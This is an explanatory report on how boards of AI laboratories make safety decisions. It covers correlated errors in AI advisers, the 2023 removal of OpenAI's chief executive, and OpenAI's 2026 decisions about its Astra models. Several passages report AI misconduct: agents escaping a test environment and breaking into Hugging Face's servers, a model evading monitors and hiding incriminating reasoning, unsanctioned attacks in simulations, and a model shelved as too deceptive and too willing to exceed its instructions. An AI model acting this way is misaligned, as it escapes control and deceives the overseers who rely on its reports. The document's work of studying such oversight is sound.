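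An assigned critic who has read only management's paper can attack its reasoning but won't know about a test it omits. If every director believes that the evaluations measure the right danger, the critic will probably believe it too, and will argue about the results instead.

The best way to widen the range of failures a board considers is to bring in people who don't share its assumptions. A board could invite a hospital's security chief, an accident investigator and a former fraud prosecutor to sign a confidentiality agreement and spend an hour writing failure stories before they hear the directors' own. It could also ask an AI system for failure stories, though a system that learned from the same writings as the directors may overlook the same dangers. When an outsider's story puzzles the experts, someone should check it before they dismiss it.

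## AI systems as advisers to a board

An outside expert can take weeks to find and brief, while an AI model can read hundreds of pages of test results in minutes. Many directors already consult one. In *AI*, Morrison (2026) reports that 82% of 104 surveyed directors of US public companies had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. More than half said their company had no policy on it. Most of this use is routine. *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, a Norwegian School of Economics (NHH) survey of 777 board members, reports that 40% used AI to read and summarise board papers, but only 20% used it to assess risks.

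### How one adviser can lower or raise shared error

Boards can use AI to get a second analysis with little effort. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* describes an Austrian chair who asked a model to simulate how a proposed acquisition might turn out. The results helped the board decide that the deal was too risky, and management has since routinely included such scenarios in its proposals.

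A second analysis helps most if it draws on something the directors haven't read. Suppose five directors, each with a competence of 0.7, all follow management's summary together half the time, and the summary is right 70% of the time. In the shared-source model, the board is right 76.8% of the time. If an AI model reads the raw test results and corrects half the misleading summaries without raising false alarms, the board's accuracy rises to 84.3%. An AI model that reads only the summary can't notice a test the summary leaves out.

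AI also makes criticism less awkward. A director can ask a model for the five best objections to a release and read them out without having to defend them and without offending the chief executive. The board can then judge the arguments on their merits, as it would with a human devil's advocate.

The danger is that all the directors consult the same model. OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey*, from a company that sells software to boards, found that 58% of directors used ChatGPT. If directors chose their tools independently, then on about 65% of five-member boards, a majority would use ChatGPT.

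If five directors always follow one AI adviser, they amount to a single vote. If they all follow it on the same half of their decisions, and it is as accurate as each of them, the correlation between their votes is 0.5, and their five votes carry about as much information as those of 1.7 independent directors. The table shows the board's accuracy when each director has a competence of 0.7 and judges independently apart from the AI's influence.

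| How the board uses the AI | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 80% | AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Everyone always follows it | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Everyone follows it half the time | 76.8% | 81.8% | 86.8% |
| Directors judge first, and the AI settles only three-to-two splits | 83.7% | 88.1% | 92.5% |

An adviser that is right 80% of the time is more accurate than any of these five directors, who are each right 70% of the time. If they all follow its advice on the same half of their decisions, each director's accuracy rises to 75%, so each would be correct to say that the AI had helped. But the board's accuracy falls from 83.7% to 81.8%, because the directors all make the same mistakes when they follow the AI. Shared advice improves on five independent judgments only if the adviser is right more than 83.7% of the time.

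In the last row, the AI's answer counts as one more opinion, formed separately from the directors' own. Directors can't hand a decision to a model, but they can agree to review the evidence again before voting if its answer contradicts the view of a narrow majority.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Directors might hope to avoid this problem by each using a different model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In the two largest datasets, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models answered 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

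| | 349 models | 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose among wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if both models have the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both models are well above average in accuracy | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

"Well above average" means one standard deviation above the mean. In the smaller dataset, accuracy mattered far more than a shared developer. One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Boards will naturally choose the most accurate models, and those models are the most likely to make the same mistakes.

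Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how shared errors limit a panel of AI models. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than its best member. Models with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, and the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

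Kohli estimated that the nine models carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. People disagree more than models about such sentences, partly through carelessness, but the comparison suggests that a board loses some independent information when directors replace their own reading with a model's.

Comparing the models' answers can't reveal every shared mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if all the models consistently make the same error, there is no contradiction to detect.

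### Guessing

A director who asks a model about an obscure fact may get a confident guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. In late October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put this rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

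These rates don't measure overall accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, but when it didn't have the right answer, it usually guessed instead of declining to answer. A board that wants to know the limits of its knowledge may be better served by a model that is slightly less accurate but guesses less often. The test covers general knowledge, so the rates may be lower when a model works from documents the board has supplied.

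### Experiments on groups with an AI adviser

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of AI critics. Groups received a recommendation from one AI system, and a language model then argued against either that recommendation or the group's majority view. The study found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helped groups judge when to rely on it.

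Larger experiments have since tested whether AI can help groups solve hidden profiles. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports on 281 groups, with 1,475 participants, that chose a city for an imaginary sporting event. Some groups had no help, some got one message urging them to share information, and others had a human or an AI facilitator. Facilitation led groups to share substantially more information, but neither kind of facilitator had a significant effect on the final decision.

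Córdova, Chiang and colleagues had more success in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026). They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate. After each new message, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for another candidate. It then took the highest-scoring action if the score was high enough. The model wasn't told which candidate was best. In some groups it messaged each member privately, and in others it messaged everyone together.

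| | No AI | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three chose the best candidate | 33% (15 of 46) | 57% (26 of 46) | 57% (26 of 46) |
| Private facts mentioned about the best candidate | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

This is good evidence that AI can improve a group's decision without knowing the answer, but part of the gain may be agreement rather than accuracy. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to be unanimous. The experiment also can't show whether the summaries, the prompts or the opposing arguments produced most of the gain. The members of each group began with different favourites, so a board whose directors all lean the same way may get less help.

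AI critics may do more for junior members than for the decision. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant felt less alone when a model also produced arguments against the majority, while another doubted that the result justified the effort. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared a model that produced its own counterarguments with one that could also pass on a junior member's objections anonymously. The model's own counterarguments broadened the discussion and improved the atmosphere, but passing on objections often made participants feel less safe and less satisfied. On a board of five, colleagues could probably guess whose objection the model was repeating, so a chair should not rely on anonymous relaying to protect a dissenter.

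### Persuasion and flattery

A group may not notice that an AI adviser is influencing it. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports studies in which 879 people, working in groups, discussed how to divide a total of $7,200 in real money among charities. Participants thought AI facilitation had improved the process, but it also measurably steered the groups and left participation as unequal as before. A board therefore shouldn't judge an AI adviser by whether directors liked the meeting.

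Flattery is a different problem, in which the model moves towards the user's opinion. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it was too flattering. If five directors have read the same reassuring paper and each asks a model why the release is safe, each will get a new list of reasons. The board may then mistake the five answers for independent confirmations, even though they all stem from one paper. Apparently nobody has measured how much flattery changes a group's decision, but a director can reduce the risk simply by asking for the best case on both sides without revealing a preference.

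### When a laboratory's own model advises its board

An AI laboratory's own model is an obvious adviser for its board. Directors can show it secret test results without sending them to a competitor, and it may be the most capable model available. But when the board must decide whether to release or restrain that model, the model's advice has three weaknesses, even if it has no wish to be released.

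Advice from a company's own AI model is no more independent than the papers executives write for the board, because they oversee how the model is trained, what standing instructions it receives and which documents it can search.

Second, a model may miss mistakes that it would make itself. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers and found that each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, in some cases especially those from its own developer. If both models chose the same wrong answer, the marker counted it as correct. A laboratory that uses one of its models to mark another's safety tests could miss dangers in the same way.

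Third, the advice is least reliable when the board needs it most, because a fault that makes a model dangerous may also distort what it reports about itself. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and that 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones call themselves safe. If a model calls itself safe, the chance that it is dangerous falls only from 10% to 8.6%. An outside adviser that also clears 95% of safe models, but only 30% of dangerous ones, would lower it to 3.4%. If the model calls itself dangerous, the chance rises to 31%. A board should therefore give little weight to a model's assurance that it is safe, but investigate any warning.

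Directors can still use the laboratory's model to find things they can check. For example, if its output lists a test failure that management's summary omits, a director can look in the test log. For judgments that nobody can check, such as whether the remaining risk is acceptable, the board should use other sources of advice.

### Which safeguards work

Boards can try to protect themselves by using models from different developers, recording private estimates before consulting any model, disclosing their prompts, and reading the source documents. Researchers have tested the first measure most directly.

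Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to decide which of two AI-written answers was better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three provided as much information as 1.4 independent models. On questions from a safety dataset, they were right 71% of the time on average, while their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different developers as among three Gemini models.

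Adding five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, to six leading models raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on the first set of questions and from 67.3% to 71.3% on the safety questions. The small models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. But this independence didn't always make up for the small models' lower competence, since the three leading models alone did best on the first set, with 93.3%.

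Another advantage of open-weight models is that a laboratory's board can run them on its own computers, which keeps confidential papers private. The small models that Hossain and colleagues tested were right only about two-thirds of the time, so they are better suited to raising questions than to settling them. Stronger open-weight models would give better advice but might make more of the same errors as the leading models.

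Models can also discuss a question together. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google talked in groups of three. Their answers became more accurate and remained so when they later answered alone. Two models can instead argue opposite sides while directors judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that people should do the judging.

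Private estimates are probably the most valuable of the other three safeguards because they preserve the directors' independent judgments, as in the last row of the first table. If five directors write down risk estimates between 1% and 20%, consult the same model, and all return with 2%, the chair can see that the model's estimate is about to replace five independent ones. The directors should then explain what in the model's answer justified the change.

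Each director can disclose the model's name and version, the full prompt, the documents supplied and the answer, so that others can see whether the director asked leading questions or gave the model only management's summary. But asking one model the same question in different words doesn't produce several independent opinions. Kohli found about the same loss of independence with three different prompts, and in the main test by Hossain and colleagues, models given different styles of prompt shared as many errors as models given the same style.

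Source documents protect against a model's guesses and omissions if someone reads them. The model should cite the page it relied on for every claim that could change a vote, and a director or the board's staff should check the claim against that page. The board could also divide the raw results among its directors, so each reads one part without AI and can notice if a summary of it is wrong.

A board can also test its AI advisers in a way it can't test its members, because a model can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate models are and which mistakes they share. A laboratory could give the models old evaluation files whose summaries are known to have been misleading, and see which models catch the problems and which miss the same ones. The models must not have seen the files in training,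 and good results on old failures would be weaker evidence of how the models would handle a new kind of danger.

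## What AI lab boards have done in practice

A lab can test its AI advisers on hundreds of old evaluations, but its directors have very few past board decisions to learn from. The only one that is public in much detail is OpenAI's removal of Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, which the board reversed within five days. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 to release one powerful model and cancel another were more directly about safety, but the public knows much less about what the directors did.

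### How OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman

The board had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner, and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Three more directors had left earlier that year, and the board had not replaced them.

On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed both him and Brockman from the board. The four were a bare majority of the six-member board, so if any one of them had sided with Altman and Brockman, a vote of the full board would have been tied.

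Sutskever described the evidence against Altman under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. At the outside directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining executives and setting them against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from one colleague, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors, by disappearing email. A second memo criticised Brockman.

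Some of the memo was third-hand. Murati had told Sutskever what another executive, Brad Lightcap, had said about why Altman left an earlier job, and Sutskever did not check this with Lightcap. Sutskever also did not ask Brockman about a similar claim concerning Brockman. The memo included Murati's account of a dispute over the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion was at issue, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Sutskever testified that no later facts had changed his view of the dispute, but that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

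The four votes were weaker evidence than four independent judgments would have been, because the directors relied so much on one colleague's information. They also had experiences of their own. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety processes. Altman said he disagreed significantly with her recollection. Toner also said two executives had described their own experiences to the board in October 2023, but she did not name them. If they were Sutskever and Murati, the board had less separate evidence than it seemed to, because one had supplied the other's documents.

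### How the removal collapsed

The board made Murati interim chief executive and then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. On 21 November, the directors agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

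Sutskever testified that at a meeting during those days, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be true, but thought it was definitely not true then. The directors had agreed to remove Altman without agreeing on how much they would sacrifice to make the removal last. They could have discovered this disagreement beforehand by asking one another what they would do if most of the staff threatened to leave.

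The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns. The directors had expected the removal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They removed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because they were concerned about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

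The summary deserves some caution because Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and because OpenAI did not publish the full findings. But Sutskever made the same main criticism, even though he had voted for the removal. He testified that the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

### Why the directors acted quickly and in secret

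Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also worried that the memos would leak. Toner gave a similar reason in 2024, saying that if Altman had suspected anything, he would have done everything he could to undermine the board and stop the directors from reaching a vote.

These reasons make sense for a board with no votes to spare. Altman could have produced a tie by winning over just one of the four. A board that suspects its chief executive of misleading it also can't simply ask that person to arrange an investigation.

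But the need for secrecy ended with the vote, and it does not explain why the directors failed to plan for what came next. They could have suspended Altman for two weeks, appointed an interim leader, and had outside lawyers check the memo and hear Altman's reply. They could also have prepared a fuller explanation for employees. They announced only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and gave no examples. WilmerHale judged the announcement accurate, but employees could not tell from it whether the board had good reasons to fire him.

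A suspension might have failed too. Altman could have rallied the staff while on leave, and employees had money at stake in a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. But a suspension would have let the directors correct a mistake or gather better evidence before they had to defend the decision as final.

### A sound process and a right decision are different things

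WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This leaves open whether removal was the better choice, because a board may have good reason to replace a chief executive it can't trust even when it doesn't have to.

The reversal also doesn't settle whether the removal was a *wrong go* or Altman's return was a mistake. It shows that employees and investors could put enough pressure on the board to undo the removal, which would have been true whether or not Altman had misled the board. OpenAI's growth since then is weak evidence too, because the directors' duty was to the mission and nobody knows how safely the company would have developed AI under someone else.

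The process is easier to judge, because its faults don't depend on how things turned out. Directors who hadn't checked third-hand claims or heard from the person accused were less likely to be right than they could have been. They also misjudged the staff's reaction, which they might have anticipated with a premortem.

### OpenAI releases one Astra model and cancels another

The 2026 decisions began in July, when OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in another model, Astra, which was still in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the company slowed Astra's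 development, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and told the White House about the delay.

By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Only a limited group of testers could use its full cyber capabilities, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026).

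The safety evidence was mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. But Astra was harder to monitor. It was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when told to do so in sabotage tests.

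The UK's AI Security Institute, an outside evaluator, later found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, as Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, and the institute's tests measured different things from OpenAI's, so neither result refutes the other. The institute published its report more than three weeks after the release. A director who had read only OpenAI's comparison would have expected the model to stay within limits better than its predecessor.

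On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a cancellation would be especially embarrassing. Jackson thinks the company deserves credit for the decision but should not have been the one to make it, because OpenAI and its competitors have strong financial reasons to release their models.

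#### What the Safety and Security Committee did

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the committee's formal role is to oversee the safety decisions of the company's leaders, and the board can reverse those decisions. This may have changed since, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

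There appears to be no public account of what the committee did about either model. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra doesn't mention the committee, and Jain described the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as the company's decision. The directors might have pressed for the cancellation, reviewed and supported it, or heard about it afterwards. It is also unclear whether they saw the findings about monitoring before GPT-6 Astra's release, or whether they voted.

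We can learn little from the release about whether the committee is active. Suppose the committee is equally likely to be active or passive, that an active committee halts one in ten of the releases executives approve, and that a passive one halts none. After a release goes ahead, the probability that the committee is active falls only from 50% to 47%. We can learn even less from the cancellation, because once executives have withdrawn a model, the committee has no release to halt.

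### What three dismissed employees told the committee

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff members: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and had studied why Astra-class models were harder to monitor. On 8 October, the three published an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that advise on or oversee the company's work.

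In the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information about Astra to the press and say they acted within the norms of their jobs. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while Korbak worked with METR. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models easy to monitor, and discussed this work with board members and senior executives. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked to have it removed when it was no longer needed, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident.

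OpenAI gives a different account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific reasons. Korbak says OpenAI gave a reason only orally, and that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR.

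Without the investigation's evidence, outsiders can't tell which account is right. According to the employees' letter, at least one safety researcher was in direct contact with board members, so the directors did not depend entirely on papers from management. But that contact depended on individual relationships, and the three employees were unsure what the company's rules allowed. Korbak and colleagues also mention rumours about the sharing of a board-level memo. They say nobody raised the matter with them before they left.

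The dismissals could discourage others from speaking even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because colleagues don't know what the three did wrong. If three employees know about a flaw and each has an independent 20% chance of telling a director, the board has a 49% chance of hearing about it. If fear halves each employee's chance, the board's chance falls to 27%. If ten employees know, the same fear lowers the board's chance from 89% to 65%. Fear therefore causes a proportionally larger drop when only a few specialists understand a problem, as may be the case with the monitoring of a new model.

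The committee could limit this damage without taking sides. It could read the investigation's evidence in confidence and tell staff whether the findings supported dismissal. It could also publish rules on what employees may tell directors and outside evaluators. Korbak and colleagues ask for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. These would also help OpenAI if its concern is the handling of sensitive information. There appears to be no public record of how the committee responded to the letter.

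In 2023, OpenAI's outside directors had to ask an executive to gather screenshots in secret. The company has since improved on this by creating an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. But a hotline works best for a report that someone can write down and send, and a technical problem, such as a model becoming harder to monitor, may take many conversations to explain.

### What twelve companies have promised

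OpenAI's written rules give its board an unusually large role in overseeing risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. For board oversight of risk, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. Those nine usually left much of the decision to release a model to the chief executive.

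The table compares OpenAI and Anthropic with G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi that scored well on outside audits, and Google DeepMind.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | G42 | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight of risk | 90% | 25% | 10% or below | 10% or below |
| Another oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 0% | 10% |
| People whose role is to challenge management | 50% | 25% | 50% | 10% or below |
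| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| External audit or review | 50% | 75% | 90% | 10% |

Anthropic scored low for its board because it had no designated risk committee. Its directors approved changes to the safety policy and received reports on models' capabilities and safeguards. The Long-Term Benefit Trust also received those reports, which explains the 75% in the second row. OpenAI scored higher for its board but zero for internal audit, so its committee had a strong power to intervene and one fewer source of information for deciding when to use it.

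These scores measure what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more than it promises or break its promises, and they did not assess whether the promised procedures would work. The judgments are partly subjective, and SaferAI, which carried out the study, had helped write G42's policy. Google DeepMind's policy may also leave out AI oversight by the board of its parent company, Alphabet.

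The study scored Anthropic on its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Axios reports that the new version weakened a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe. Under the old policy, the directors had to approve such changes, so they presumably approved this one. It may have been one of the most important decisions an AI laboratory's board made this year, but the directors' votes do not appear to be public.

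### A proposal for public decision records

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make such decisions visible. Before acting on any consequential decision, a laboratory would record who supplied the evidence, who made the decision, who challenged it and what they said, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. It would add the outcome later.

An independent supervisor would read the full record and keep the challengers' names confidential. The public would see a summary that named the person who made the decision and stated whether anyone had challenged it. The laboratory could also publish how many decisions it had recorded, how many it had changed after a challenge, and how many it had stopped. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number changed after a challenge is the best indicator of control, because a laboratory with good procedures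 may rarely need to stop anything at the last moment.

For GPT-6.1 Astra, even a short summary could show whether the Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the cancellation before it took effect. For the 2023 removal, a full record would have shown that much of the memo came from one colleague and that nobody had asked Altman about its claims. Requiring directors to write down where their evidence came from may be the proposal's most useful feature for a board, because they will find it harder to overlook that they are all relying on the same source.

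Under the proposal, one named person owns each decision. Directors decide together, so the proposal needs some adjustment for boards. A record could include the name of the executive who approved a release and each director's vote on halting it. If the committee took no vote, the record should include that too.

Publishing names has drawbacks. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that people who face too much personal blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend, and compare them to surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing very sick patients. A board could similarly refuse to release a useful model because nobody will blame a director for harm the release might have prevented. Directors may also conform more when they know others will read the record, as newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee seem to have done.

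Staff can also keep a record badly, by adding a challenge after the decision or by defining "consequential" so narrowly that the record leaves out earlier choices, such as which tests to run. Even a careful record can include only what somebody has recognised. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but that nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. A record of a decision made in June would therefore have omitted that significance, which was the most important fact.

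Nobody appears to have tested these records at an AI laboratory. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw on practices in fields such as aviation, banking and medicine, and acknowledge that the theories they cite do not establish that their measures would work. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for this kind of review. Still, a laboratory could try the idea with little effort by recording its next three major decisions and asking its directors whether the records showed them anything they had missed.

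### How much a few cases can show

The events of 2023 show that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough to make the dismissal stick. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a laboratory will sometimes give up a planned release for safety reasons, even when the timing is awkward.

These cases are too few to estimate how often boards decide badly. Suppose the removal and the two Astra decisions were a random sample of major decisions, and exactly one involved a poor process. The 95% confidence interval for the share of all major decisions made that way would run from about 1% to 91%. The sample is also far from random, because journalists and courts investigate conflicts. Outsiders may never hear about a committee that quietly persuades executives to delay a model.

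The cases also don't show whether a different procedure would have led to a better result. We can't know, for example, what would have happened in November 2023 if OpenAI's board had suspended its CEO and investigated. The cases are more useful for finding weaknesses that a board can check itself for, such as unverified claims, reliance on one colleague, or the lack of a plan for a staff revolt.

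The best evidence about the 2023 removal is Sutskever's account of the memo, which emerged almost two years later and only because Musk had sued. Outsiders have no comparable testimony about the Astra decisions. Unless OpenAI publishes more, they may have to wait for another lawsuit to learn what its committee knew.
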